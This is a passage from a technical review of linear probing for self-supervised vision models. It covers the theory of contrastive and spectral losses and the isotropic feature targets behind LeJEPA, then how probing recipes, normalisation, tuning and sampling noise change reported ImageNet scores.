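3. The quantity inside ℓ is now f(x)ᵀ(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which is the score difference of a linear classifier whose weights are the class averages.
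4. If the two classes happen to be the same, the difference is zero and the loss is ℓ(0) = 1. These cases contribute p to the total. Subtracting p and dividing by 1 − p leaves the loss on pairs of different classes.

So contrastive training uses a noisy version of a linear classifier, in which single images replace class averages. With 1,000 equally likely classes, p is 0.001, and a contrastive loss of 0.2 guarantees an average classification loss of at most 0.199. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least 1, so average error on two-class tasks is below 20%. The guarantee does not extend directly to a single task with all 1,000 classes.

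The contrastive loss may not get that low, because the third image sometimes belongs to the same class as x. Arora and colleagues call this class collision. The expected loss in a collision is at least 1, and higher if the features of a class are widely spread. Using more negative images makes collisions more common. In a SimCLR batch of 4,096 photographs, each copy is compared with 8,190 copies of other photographs. If the photographs came from 1,000 equally common classes, about eight of those copies would share its class. Arora and colleagues found that adding negatives beyond some point can hurt performance.

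The larger problem is the assumption that x and x⁺ are independent given the class. The first step of the proof depends on this assumption because it averages x⁺ over the whole class while holding x fixed. In practice, x and x⁺ are two crops of one photograph. In a photograph of a dog, for example, both crops show the same dog, lawn and light, and their shared class explains only a little of their similarity.

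### The augmentation graph

HaoChen and colleagues do not assume that two views of an image are independent given its class. They reason that two very different photographs of French bulldogs may be linked by a chain of intermediate photographs, where random cropping and colour changes could produce the same view from each photograph and the next. Chains linking a dog to a cat should be much rarer.

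They turn this into a graph whose vertices are all the views that augmentation could ever produce from any natural image. The weight between views x and x′ is the probability of getting that pair by choosing a random image and augmenting it twice:

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[A(x \mid \bar{x})\, A(x' \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

where A(x | x̄) is the probability that image x̄ yields view x. Write w_x for the total weight at x. Dividing each weight by √(w_x w_x′) gives the normalised adjacency matrix, Ā. The eigenvectors of Ā with the largest eigenvalues vary little across heavily weighted edges, so they pick out groups of views with many links inside and few links outside. Spectral clustering, an older method for dividing graphs into groups, relies on the same fact.

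Nobody could write down this matrix, since the graph has a vertex for every possible view. But HaoChen and colleagues prove that a neural network can find the eigenvectors indirectly, by minimising what they call the spectral contrastive loss:

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

Here x and x⁺ are views of one image, and x⁻ is a view of an independently chosen image. If F is the matrix with one row, √w_x f(x), for each view x, then expanding the squared difference between Ā and FFᵀ gives this loss plus a constant. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation to Ā with d features uses its top d eigenvectors. The network's features may be a rotated or rescaled version of these eigenvectors, but this does not affect the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

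The theorem uses two quantities. The first, α, is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting an image's class from a single random view. It is small if views rarely cross between classes. The second, ρ_i, measures connectivity. The conductance φ(S) of a set of views S is the share of the set's total weight that lies on edges leaving it, and ρ_i is the lowest that the largest conductance of any group can be when all the views are divided into i groups. If ρ_i is large, every division into i groups must cut many edges.

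For r classes, d ≥ 2r features, and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss over the whole population, the linear probe error of the resulting backbone f* satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}(f^*) \leq \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}^{2}}\right)$$

The symbol Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors in d. The error is therefore small if few views cross between classes and the views within each class are hard to split further. A second theorem covers finite data and requires the number of labelled images to grow only in proportion to the number of features.

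The classes in the test don't have to match the groups in the graph. If each dog breed forms its own well-connected group, the same features can separate one breed from another or dogs from cats, as long as d is more than twice the number of groups. This fits the practice of testing one backbone on several sets of labels.

### A graph with eight views

For example, suppose there are four photographs of dogs and four of cats, all equally likely, and eight possible views. The four dog views form a ring. Dog photograph 1 yields dog view 1 or 2, photograph 2 yields view 2 or 3, photograph 3 yields view 3 or 4, and photograph 4 yields view 4 or 1. The four cat views form a ring in the same way. One percent of the time, augmentation removes so much of a photograph that it instead yields the view at the same position in the other ring.

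The best guess from a view is the class of its ring, which is wrong 1% of the time, so α = 0.01. Two views of one photograph fall in different rings with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. The eigenvalues of Ā are 1, 0.96, 0.5, 0.5, 0.48, 0.48, 0 and 0.

With two features, the spectral contrastive loss is lowest when every dog view has the features (1, 0.98) and every cat view has (1, −0.98), or any rotation of these. Dog views 1 and 3 get identical features even though no photograph can produce both. They are linked only through views 2 and 4, but the eigenvectors also give similar values to views that are linked indirectly. A linear classifier using the second feature classifies 99% of views correctly, and a vote over each photograph's views classifies every photograph correctly.

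The theorem gives a much more pessimistic result. It requires at least four features here, and with four, the relevant connectivity is ρ₂. The best division into two groups is dogs against cats, so ρ₂ is only 0.02 and α/ρ₂² is about 25, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With six features, ρ₃ applies. Any division into three groups must cut through a ring, which raises the connectivity to 0.26 and lowers the ratio to 0.14. Because of the hidden constants, 0.14 is not an actual bound on the error, but the drop shows why the theorem's guarantee is better with more features than classes.

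Stronger augmentation has two opposing effects on the bound. It links more views within a class, which raises ρ, but it also makes more views ambiguous, which raises α. HaoChen and colleagues prove the first effect for the simple case in which augmentation adds a little random noise, showing that ρ grows at least in proportion to the noise.

### Equal losses and unequal accuracy

If we remove the ambiguous views, along with photographs 2 and 4 of each class, the graph falls into four disconnected pairs, namely dog views 1 and 2, dog views 3 and 4, and the same for cats. All four pairs have an eigenvalue of 1, so two features can't represent them all, and the loss doesn't determine which features are learned. The features might separate dogs from cats, or they might group dog views 1 and 2 with cat views 1 and 2, and all the other views together. The loss is −2 in both cases, but linear accuracy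 is 100% in the first and 50% in the second.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that this problem is widespread. In their main example, each input is a list of numbers equal to +1 or −1, and the class depends on a weighted sum of the first few. Augmentation leaves those few unchanged and multiplies all the others by one random number between 0 and 1. Although this changes only the numbers that are irrelevant to the class, no two inputs share a view, because every number keeps its sign and the signs identify the original input.

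The table gives the results. The first two rows are for representations constructed by hand, and the others are for representations learned in training. An MLP is a small network of fully connected layers, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to succeed | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to fail | 4.939 | 50% |
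| MLP | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| MLP with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed representations tie for the lowest loss in the table, but one of them classifies no better than guessing. Among the trained networks, the one with the highest loss has the best accuracy. A linear network avoids the bad solution because it is not flexible enough to represent it.

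Saunshi and colleagues prove more generally that if no two inputs share a view, any backbone's features can be shuffled among the inputs without raising the contrastive loss. This is because the loss only rewards keeping different inputs apart, regardless of which inputs are neighbours. The shuffle ruins linear accuracy because, by Cover's count, linear classifiers can produce only a tiny fraction of all labellings when inputs greatly outnumber features, and a shuffled labelling will almost never be close to one of them. So no guarantee based only on the augmentations, the loss and the number of features can be useful in this setting.

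Whether real images are in this setting is harder to settle. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images a SimCLR-style view came from. The average accuracy was above 99.5%. They show that with so little overlap, HaoChen and colleagues' bound is informative only if the loss is extremely close to its minimum. The permitted gap is proportional to the square of the identification error, and that square is at most 0.000025 here.

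This is weaker evidence against the augmentation graph than it seems, because the graph contains every possible natural image. HaoChen and colleagues themselves expect that two images in a dataset will almost never share a view. The intermediate bulldogs may exist in the population without appearing in any set of 5,000 photographs. But nobody can list the population, so the connectivity that the bound depends on remains unmeasured for real images.

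The experiments with different architectures don't depend on this dispute. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations, a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network that alternates between mixing patches and mixing features) had similar losses and similar accuracy. Saunshi and colleagues also added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, so that a model could match the image's views using those pixels alone. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached much lower losses than the ResNet, but their linear accuracy fell almost to chance, while the ResNet's barely changed.

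Linear separability seems to come from the augmentations, the architecture and the optimiser together. Theory that considers only the loss explains how it can arise, but not why it arises so reliably in practice. Saunshi and colleagues partly address this with a bound that also depends on the type of network. The bound explains the linear network's success in their example, but nobody has a comparable result for a realistic vision transformer.

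### Equal variance in every direction

Another theoretical approach is to start from the probe and work out which features would suit it best. Balestriero and LeCun do this to justify LeJEPA's Gaussian target, which is isotropic, meaning that the features have the same variance in every direction.

Their probe predicts a number instead of a class, by least squares with an L2 penalty of strength λ. They compare two sets of features that contain the same information and have the same total variance. In one set, the variance is equal in all directions. In the other, some directions have more than others. They prove two results:

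- **Bias.** With a penalty, there is always some task for which the uneven features give a more biased probe, meaning one whose weights are further from the true ones on average.
- **Variance.** Without a penalty, the weights fitted to uneven features vary more from one training sample to another.

Let Z be the matrix of training features, with one row per image, and let s₁ to s_d be the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, which are roughly the number of images times the variance in each direction. If the task depends on direction j alone, an L2 penalty of strength λ shrinks the fitted weight by a fraction λ/(s_j + λ) of its true value. Without a penalty, the total variance of the fitted weights is σ²(1/s₁ + … + 1/s_d), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. For a fixed sum of eigenvalues, this total is smallest when the eigenvalues are all equal.

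This example uses two features and 100 images. Both features have variance 1 in the isotropic case, and their variances are 1.9 and 0.1 in the uneven case. If there is a penalty, it is 10.

| | Isotropic (1 and 1) | Uneven (1.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage if the task uses the first feature | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Shrinkage if the task uses the second feature | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Total variance of the weights, no penalty | 0.020σ² | 0.105σ² |
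| Average variance of the predictions, no penalty | 0.020σ² | 0.020σ² |

The first two rows show that the bias result is about the worst case. Uneven features are much worse for a task that depends on the weak direction, and slightly better for one that depends on the strong direction. If the tasks people care about mostly depend on the strong directions, uneven features are the better choice.

The last row is a more serious problem for the variance result, because users care about predictions rather than weights. The weight on the weak feature is very uncertain, but the feature is also small, so the uncertainty has little effect on the output. The variance of a prediction for features z is σ²zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z. Averaged over the training images, this is exactly σ²d/n for d features and n images, whatever the covariance of the features. For new images from the same distribution, it is about σ²d/n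 when n is much larger than d. This again reflects the invariance to stretching and mixing, since a least-squares probe without a penalty makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of features.

So the variance result is no reason to expect isotropic features to give better predictions, at least when the linear model is correct and the test images resemble the training images. The result could still matter if the test images vary much more than the training images in the weak directions.

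The bias result carries over to predictions. In the example, the penalty removes a quarter of the variance of a target that depends on the weak feature, compared with less than 1% in the isotropic case. But the effect fades with more labels. With 10,000 images and the same penalty, the worst shrinkage falls from 50% to 1%. Isotropy should therefore help most when labels are scarce, the penalty is strong and the task depends on weak features. It should matter much less in standard linear probing on ImageNet, which uses over a million labels and often little or no penalty.

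Both results also depend only on the variances, so neither requires a Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun derive the Gaussian shape from nearest-neighbour and kernel readouts, which predict by averaging over nearby labelled images. These averages are biased wherever the density of images changes quickly, because more neighbours lie on one side. The isotropic Gaussian has the smallest average squared slope of the log density for a fixed total variance. Their nearest-neighbour result also assumes that the target is equally likely to vary in any direction of feature space.

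### Which tasks the features should suit

Several papers from 2026 examine that assumption about tasks. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026), which extends LeJEPA to pairs of data types, shows that the isotropic target follows from treating all directions of the task as equally likely. A different prior over tasks changes which distribution is best. For example, when the tasks link two data types, the best features are correlated across the types.

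*Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about spectral features, the kind that HaoChen and colleagues' loss produces. The value of a spectral feature for linear probing is its strength across views multiplied by its weight in the expected tasks. Keeping the strongest features is optimal if all task weights are equal. If the weights differ, a method that ignores tasks may drop the more useful feature. For example, a feature with strength 0.5 and task weight 3 is more valuable than one with strength 0.9 and task weight 1.

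Even so, isotropy (equal variance in all directions) has some value because it makes a probe's error less dependent on the target. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) proves that the more uneven the variances are, the more the error of a penalised linear probe depends on whether the target aligns with the dominant directions. The paper uses isotropy to favour layers whose probes behave consistently, and explicitly not as a sign of task relevance.

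*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) is the most direct challenge to LeJEPA. It shows that LeJEPA's regulariser, the term meant to make the features Gaussian, enforces this only weakly. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 vectors that used just 48 of 64 dimensions, and the regulariser scored them as closer to an isotropic Gaussian than real samples from one. Features from actual LeJEPA training also spread over far fewer dimensions than were available.

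They then argue that the Gaussian target is itself a mistake. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the other term of LeJEPA's loss, which brings views of one image together, is lower if images whose views disagree have shorter vectors. These images tend to be ambiguous and lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction. The Gaussian regulariser penalises this dependence.

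To test the idea, Das and Chaudhari replaced LeJEPA's regulariser with separate penalties on lengths, directions and the dependence between them. They trained ViT-Base models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged three runs of each version. Linear probing accuracy was 78.9% with the original regulariser, 80.0% with all three penalties, and 81.0% without the penalty on dependence. A refined version, PolarReg, reached 78.8% on ImageNet-1k with a ViT-Large, compared with 77.0% for VISReg after the same number of epochs.

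These results count against a Gaussian distribution, but not really against equal variances. PolarReg still pushes the features' directions to be uniform and their lengths to be distributed as they would be in a Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari prove that features which meet both conditions have nearly equal variance in every direction, within 12.5% for 256 dimensions. The two linear-probe results don't depend on the property they dropped.

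### Recovering the variables behind an image

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a different reason to expect linear structure. Klindt et al. assume that a few hidden variables, such as position or lighting, generate each image through an unknown nonlinear process. They prove that, under certain conditions, a backbone that minimises LeJEPA's loss recovers those variables exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. Any linear function of the hidden variables is then also a linear function of the features.

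The result holds when the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian and have some correlation c, between 0 and 1, across two views of an image. The proof splits each feature into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, whose correlations across the two views are c, c², c³ and so on. If c is 0.9, a purely linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while one with a tenth of its variance in the quadratic part and the rest in the linear part has a correlation of 0.891. Matching the features of the two views as closely as possible therefore removes every nonlinear part.

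Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the variables are Gaussian. Their experiments with a simulated two-jointed arm are consistent with this. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear map from the features explained up to 95% of the variance in the angles. When the angles came from a goal-directed controller, which breaks several of the assumptions, the overall scores for the linear match between features and angles never exceeded 50%.

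The hidden variables behind natural photographs are unknown, so as a weaker test, Klindt and colleagues trained linear probes to detect nine annotated traits in ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet photographs for properties such as pose and background. Average balanced accuracy was 67.7% for LeJEPA and 58.9% for DINO, which used the same architecture and pretraining images. DINOv2, pretrained on far more images, reached 65.6%.

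Classes may not be linearly separable even if a backbone recovers the hidden variables perfectly. Perfect recovery would only make the best linear classifier on the features as good as the best one on the variables themselves. A linear probe can identify dogs if they lie on one side of a flat boundary in those variables, but the backbone would still score poorly if dogs occupy two opposite corners, like a class in the four-cluster example.

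## Choices in the protocol that change the score

A published linear probing score comes from the classifier that one training recipe produced, which may be much less accurate than the best linear classifier for the features. Recipes differ in which features they use, how they scale them, how they train the probe and how they crop the images, so the same backbone can get very different scores. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, trained probes on an MAE ViT-Base with published weights, using three recipes from well-known papers. The probes scored 32.3%, 59.1% and 67.3% on ImageNet.

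### One set of weights, three recipes

Lee and colleagues tested six self-supervised models, using the developers' released weights. Five were ViT-Smalls, and the MAE model was a ViT-Base. They added DeiT, a ViT-Small trained with ImageNet labels, for comparison. They applied the probing recipes from the DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE papers to every model. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method for vision transformers, and iBOT adds masked prediction to a loss like DINO's.

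Only the MAE recipe normalises the features before the linear classifier. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the other two recipes with batch normalisation (BN), which rescales each feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Model | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | MAE recipe | DINO recipe + BN | MoCo v3 recipe + BN | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
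| DeiT (supervised) | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| Mugs | 77.9 | 72.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| iBOT | 77.8 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| MSN | 76.6 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| DINO | 76.9 | 70.5 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| MAE | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 27.3 |

Without normalisation, the ranking of the six self-supervised models depends on the recipe. MoCo v3 comes fifth with DINO's recipe and second with its own. Mugs ranks first with one of these recipes and MSN with the other. Switching between the two changes a model's score by 3 to 27 points.

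With normalisation, the same switch changes no score by more than 1.5 points, even though the recipes still differ in optimiser settings, batch size and learning rate. All three normalised columns also rank the six models in the same order as k-NN classification. Normalisation made little difference to the supervised model, whose features already suited many recipes, perhaps because they were trained with a linear classifier on top.

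The recipe can also distort a researcher's view of which parts of a method matter. Mugs combines three training objectives. When Lee and colleagues pretrained it for 100 epochs with only one of them, the "local group" objective, it scored 31.3% with DINO's recipe and 66.4% with MAE's. The full method scored 75.0% and 74.4%, respectively. Dropping the other two objectives lowered the score by about 44 points with DINO's recipe but only 8 with MAE's.

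### What normalisation does

Batch normalisation before the classifier works in four steps.

1. For each feature j, compute the mean μ_j and variance σ_j² over the training images in the current batch.
2. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Train the linear classifier on the rescaled features.
4. For validation images, use averages of μ_j and σ_j² saved during training.

The rescaled feature is

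$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Standard batch normalisation then multiplies each feature by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Lee and colleagues fixed these at 1 and 0.

A probe that normalises the features before the linear classifier is still a linear probe. Normalisation shifts and rescales the features, which doesn't change the best possible linear accuracy, but gradient descent usually gets close to that accuracy much sooner.

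For example, suppose a probe has two uncorrelated features with means of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and minimises half the squared error, which is easier to work through than cross-entropy. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weight on feature j by 1 − ησ_j². The first feature limits the learning rate, because above 0.02 its weight overshoots by more at each step and training diverges. At a rate of 0.01, that weight is correct after one step, but the weight on the second feature loses only 0.01% of its error per step and needs about 23,000 steps to reduce the error to a tenth of its starting value. If both features are normalised to a standard deviation of 1, a rate of 0.1 achieves the same reduction for both weights in 22 steps.

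No single learning rate suits both of the original features. If the narrow one separates two breeds of dog, a probe whose training stops early will confuse them, even though a linear classifier could use that feature to tell them apart.

Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to unequal variances, because the probe's offsets can compensate for a difference in means. The offsets do this in the best classifier, but a large mean also slows training. For a single feature with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, changing the weight has nearly the same effect as changing the offset, so the squared-error surface has about 10,000 times more curvature in one direction than in another. Subtracting the mean makes the curvature equal in all directions.

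They also found that MAE and MoCo v3, the two models that did badly with DINO's recipe, have features with unusually wide distributions. The poor results are probably due to a few dimensions being much wider than the rest, as in the two-feature example. Width alone can't be the reason, because DINO's recipe has a very low learning rate and making every feature wider would have sped up learning.

Marks and colleagues compared probes with and without batch normalisation on a larger set of models. Normalisation greatly improved accuracy for SimSiam and for MaskFeat, a masked image modelling method that predicts edge statistics instead of pixels, but made no difference for DINO. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, however, normalisation raised DINO's score by 4.7 points with MoCo v3's recipe and lowered it by 0.6 with DINO's own. So DINO features can do without normalisation if the learning rate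 suits them, but an evaluator who takes the rate from another paper can't be sure it does.

The 0.6-point loss shows that normalisation can lower accuracy. A probe stopped early on raw features relies mainly on the directions that vary most, which acts as a form of regularisation. Normalisation gives small, noisy features the same influence as large ones. It also rescales each feature separately, so correlations between features remain. Two normalised features with a correlation of 0.99 still produce a loss surface about 200 times more curved in one direction than in the other.

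### Which features the probe receives

A probe normally uses the output of the last block, but these features aren't always the most linearly separable, because the last layers tend to specialise in the pretraining task. Some recipes therefore concatenate the outputs of several layers. For a ViT-Small, DINO, iBOT and Mugs concatenate the CLS tokens of the last four blocks. For a ViT-Base, they use only the last block and concatenate its CLS token with the average of its patch tokens.

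Joining vectors also makes the probe bigger. For a ViT-Small, going from one CLS token to four raises the number of trainable parameters from 385,000 to about 1.5 million, so comparing a four-token score with a one-token score partly compares probe sizes.

With all of ImageNet's labels, the effect is usually small, as it was for the MUGS model that Dubois and colleagues tested. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder*, Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) found that adding averaged patch tokens to the CLS token raised the accuracy of a DINOv2 ViT-Base from 80.1% to 80.4%. The same addition raised accuracy from 83.5% to 83.8% for a version whose last four blocks they had retrained to produce similar features for a photograph, a depth map and a segmentation map of the same scene.

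The choice between the CLS token and the patch average can matter more, especially if the pretraining loss applies to only one of them. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss penalty on the CLS token to keep the backbone's features spread over many directions. In a video version, a probe on the CLS token scored 45.7% on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips labelled with human actions. A probe on the averaged tokens of the same frozen network scored 43.4%, and a small attention layer that learns how to weight the tokens reached 62.0%.

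The choice between the CLS token and averaged tokens changes which model leads in Demirel and colleagues' main comparison on that dataset. Their model scores 45.7% with the CLS token, while LeVJEPA, an earlier method, scores 44.6% with averaged tokens. If both models use averaged tokens, LeVJEPA is ahead by 1.2 points. Demirel and colleagues report all these figures and argue that the CLS token is the natural choice for their model because it is the vector they regularised. This is reasonable for someone who will use the CLS token, but the 1.1-point lead depends on a choice that they did not also try for LeVJEPA.

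### Learning rate and training length

Learning rate and training length vary widely across published recipes. The table lists four older recipes, as Lee and colleagues describe them, and two from 2026. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (De Plaen, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents MULAN, which extends BYOL with a separate predictor for each kind of crop. Omnivorous DINO is a version of DINOv2 retrained by Kabra and colleagues.

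| Recipe | Features | Normalisation | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-Small | Last four CLS tokens | None | 0.001 | 1,024 | 100 |
| MoCo v3 | Last CLS token | None | 3 | 4,096 | 90 |
| MAE | Last CLS token | Batch normalisation | 0.1 | 16,384 | 90 |
| MSN | Last CLS token | Batch normalisation | 6.4 | 16,384 | 100 |
| MULAN, ViT-Small (2026) | Last four CLS tokens | Standardised features | 0.005 | 512 | 100 |
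| Omnivorous DINO (2026) | CLS token, with or without patch average | None described | Best of five, from 0.15 to 2 | Not given | 10 |

The learning rates can't be compared directly because MAE's recipe uses LARS, an optimiser that rescales the step for each layer, while most others use ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Batch size also matters because it determines the number of updates per epoch. Training for 100 epochs at DINO's batch size takes about 125,000 updates, while 90 epochs at MAE's takes about 7,000.

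Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates roughly measures how far the weights can move. By this measure, MoCo v3's recipe allows nearly 700 times as much movement as DINO's. A probe that needs large weights on narrow features can't reach them with DINO's recipe, which fits MoCo v3's fall from 73.2% to 47.8%. Lee and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate, optimiser and number of epochs separately, so their data don't show the effect of each. Since normalisation removed nearly all the differences, most of the effect must come from how these settings interact with feature scale.

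De Plaen and colleagues standardise the features with means and variances computed on ImageNet so that they can use a learning rate of 0.005 for every model instead of tuning it for each one. Kabra and colleagues instead try five rates per model. This adapts the probe to each backbone but requires five training runs, and their rates cover only a 13-fold range, much narrower than the range of fixed rates in the table, which run from 0.001 to 6.4.

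DINOv2's results suggest that the five learning rates weren't enough for it. Its ViT-Base scored 80.4% in Kabra and colleagues' linear probing, below the 81.9% it scored in their k-NN test. A linear probe doesn't have to beat k-NN, but it did for all six self-supervised models in every normalised column of Lee and colleagues' table. Training for ten epochs on features that may have uneven scales could easily leave a probe short of its best accuracy.

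This makes it harder to interpret the 3.4-point gain in linear probing that Kabra and colleagues' retrained model achieved over the original DINOv2. They suggest that aligning photographs with depth and segmentation maps made the features richer in meaning. Yet the two models' k-NN scores were nearly identical, at 81.97% and 81.94%. The retraining may have made the classes more linearly separable without changing which images are neighbours. It may also have evened out the feature scales, so that a short run of probe training works better. Normalising both sets of features and training both probes for longer would help distinguish these explanations.

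### Cropping and resolution

Most recipes train the probe on a different random crop of each training image in every epoch. MULAN's recipe keeps at least 8% of the image area, resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels and flips half the crops horizontally. Lee and colleagues instead resize the training images to 256 pixels and crop them to 224, which always keeps most of the image.

Random crops could raise or lower the score. Over 100 epochs, the probe trains on 128 million different crops instead of 1.28 million fixed feature vectors, which makes it harder to memorise chance patterns in the training set. Dubois and colleagues' decomposition suggests that such overfitting is a large part of the error for many models. But a crop covering 8% of a photograph labelled "beagle" may contain only grass. Crops also change the apparent size of objects. If the crop's area is equally likely to be anything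 between 8% and 100% of a square image, an object looks about a third larger in training, on average, than in the central crop used at test time.

Image resolution changes what the backbone can detect. Doubling an image's width and height gives a vision transformer four times as many patches, so a small or distant object covers more of them. Each feature vector stays the same length, so the probe stays the same size. But the backbone may do worse if it wasn't pretrained on images of that size, because its position information has to stretch over a larger grid.

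Models can process images of the same size at different levels of detail because their patch sizes differ. DINOv2's ViT-Base uses 14-pixel patches, so it divides a 224×224-pixel image into 256 patches, 31% more than the 196 in a model with 16-pixel patches.

Lee and colleagues kept cropping and resolution constant, so the large differences in their table come from other settings. Neither they nor Marks and colleagues isolated the effect of cropping or resolution on a linear probe, and the size of that effect remains unclear for these models.

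### Tuning on the images that produce the score

Many papers choose settings using the same validation images on which they report accuracy. Kabra and colleagues, for instance, train a probe at each of five learning rates and report the best validation accuracy.

Reporting the best of several noisy scores overstates accuracy on average, because the highest score is likely to have benefited from luck. Suppose five probes are equally accurate, and any two of them differ in whether they classify an image correctly on 2% of validation images. The random error in each score then has a standard deviation of about 0.045 points, and the best of the five would on average exceed the true accuracy by 1.16 times that, or about 0.05 points. The bias is small because the probes make mostly the same mistakes on the same 50,000 images. It grows slowly with the number of attempts, reaching about 0.11 points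 for the best of 90 independent attempts. Successive epochs of one training run are far from independent, so the bias from picking the best of 90 epochs should be smaller.

Unequal tuning distorts comparisons more. A team that tries many settings for its own model but only one default setting for a competitor's may understate the competitor's score by several points, or by 25 in a case like MoCo v3's. Kabra and colleagues avoid this problem by running the same search for both of their models.

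Evaluators can easily remove the selection bias by withholding 50 training images per class (4% of the labels) and choosing the settings on those. They then retrain the probe on all the training images and use the validation set once. If the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, it has already processed the withheld images, so accuracy on them will be too high. That hardly matters for choosing a learning rate if the same rate is also best for new images.

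Lee and colleagues point out that developers also use linear probing to tune pretraining, because it is a fairly quick test. The validation set has therefore already influenced the augmentations, loss weights and architectures of many published models before anyone trains the final probe.

### How large a gap has to be

Even with perfect tuning, sampling noise gives an accuracy p measured on n images a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For ImageNet's validation set, this is 0.19 points at 75% accuracy and 0.16 points at 85%.

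Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If the models have nearly equal accuracy, and a share q of the n images is classified correctly by only one of them, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n). For q = 8%, the standard error is 0.13 points, so a gap must be about 0.25 points to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level. For q = 2%, a gap of 0.12 points is enough. Calculating q requires both models' predictions for each image, not just their scores.

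De Plaen and colleagues report 78.3% for a ViT-Base trained with MULAN and 78.2% for DINO, and rightly describe the two as matching, since the difference is only about 50 images. This comparison also leaves out the randomness in training the probe and the backbone, which can add more uncertainty than the choice of test images.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Some settings should be the same for every model, including the labelled images, cropping, resolution, normalisation and the data used for tuning. The learning rate is an exception, because the same value can suit one model's features and not another's. It makes more sense to run the same learning-rate search for every model, or to normalise the features and check that the probes have converged.

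Researchers disagree about how far to adapt the protocol to each model. Lee and colleagues argue that a truly general representation should be insensitive to such settings, so a bad score with an unsuitable recipe would count against the backbone. This seems too harsh when feature scale is the only problem, because users can divide the features by their standard deviations. MAE's 32.3% would mislead anyone who planned to do so. Needing a particular layer or token is more of a practical limitation, since users have to find out which one works. A fair test could try the same few options for every model, such as the CLS token, the patch average and both together, and choose the best for each on held-out training images.

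Marks and colleagues used one typical recipe from the literature for all 26 of their models because differences in tuning confound published scores, accepting that some results would differ from the original papers. Demirel and colleagues ran public models through their own pipeline where they could, using a standard ImageNet probe from Lightly, an open-source library. With a ViT-Base, they got 77.2% for DINO, 78.5% for iBOT and 75.9% for MoCo v3. De Plaen and colleagues list published scores of 78.2%, 79.5% and 76.7% for the same methods and architecture. If both sets of scores come from the same released weights, as seems likely, the change of recipe lowered all three by about a point. The ranking stayed the same, but a new model tested with one recipe and compared with scores from the other could gain or lose a point because of the recipe alone.

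## What linear probing costs

Evaluating every model with the same pipeline makes a comparison fairer but requires many more runs. The frozen backbone uses nearly all the compute, so the total depends mostly on how many times each image passes through it. Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Global-Local Self-Distillation for Visual Representation Learning*, call linear probing "quite computationally intensive", while Balestriero and colleagues call it "not very computationally expensive". Both descriptions are fair, because linear probing usually takes far more compute than k-NN classification and less than fine-tuning.

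### Counting backbone passes

A ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches sends n = 197 tokens of d = 768 numbers through 12 blocks. Each block needs about 12nd² multiply-adds for its weight matrices and 2n²d for the attention between tokens. Turning the patches into tokens at the start takes another 196d², so the total for one image is

$$12\,(12nd^2 + 2n^2d) + 196d^2 \approx 17.56 \text{ billion}$$

Minor operations such as normalisation bring this to about 17.58 billion. For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1k, the sums are:

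- **One pass over the training set:** about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ multiply-adds.
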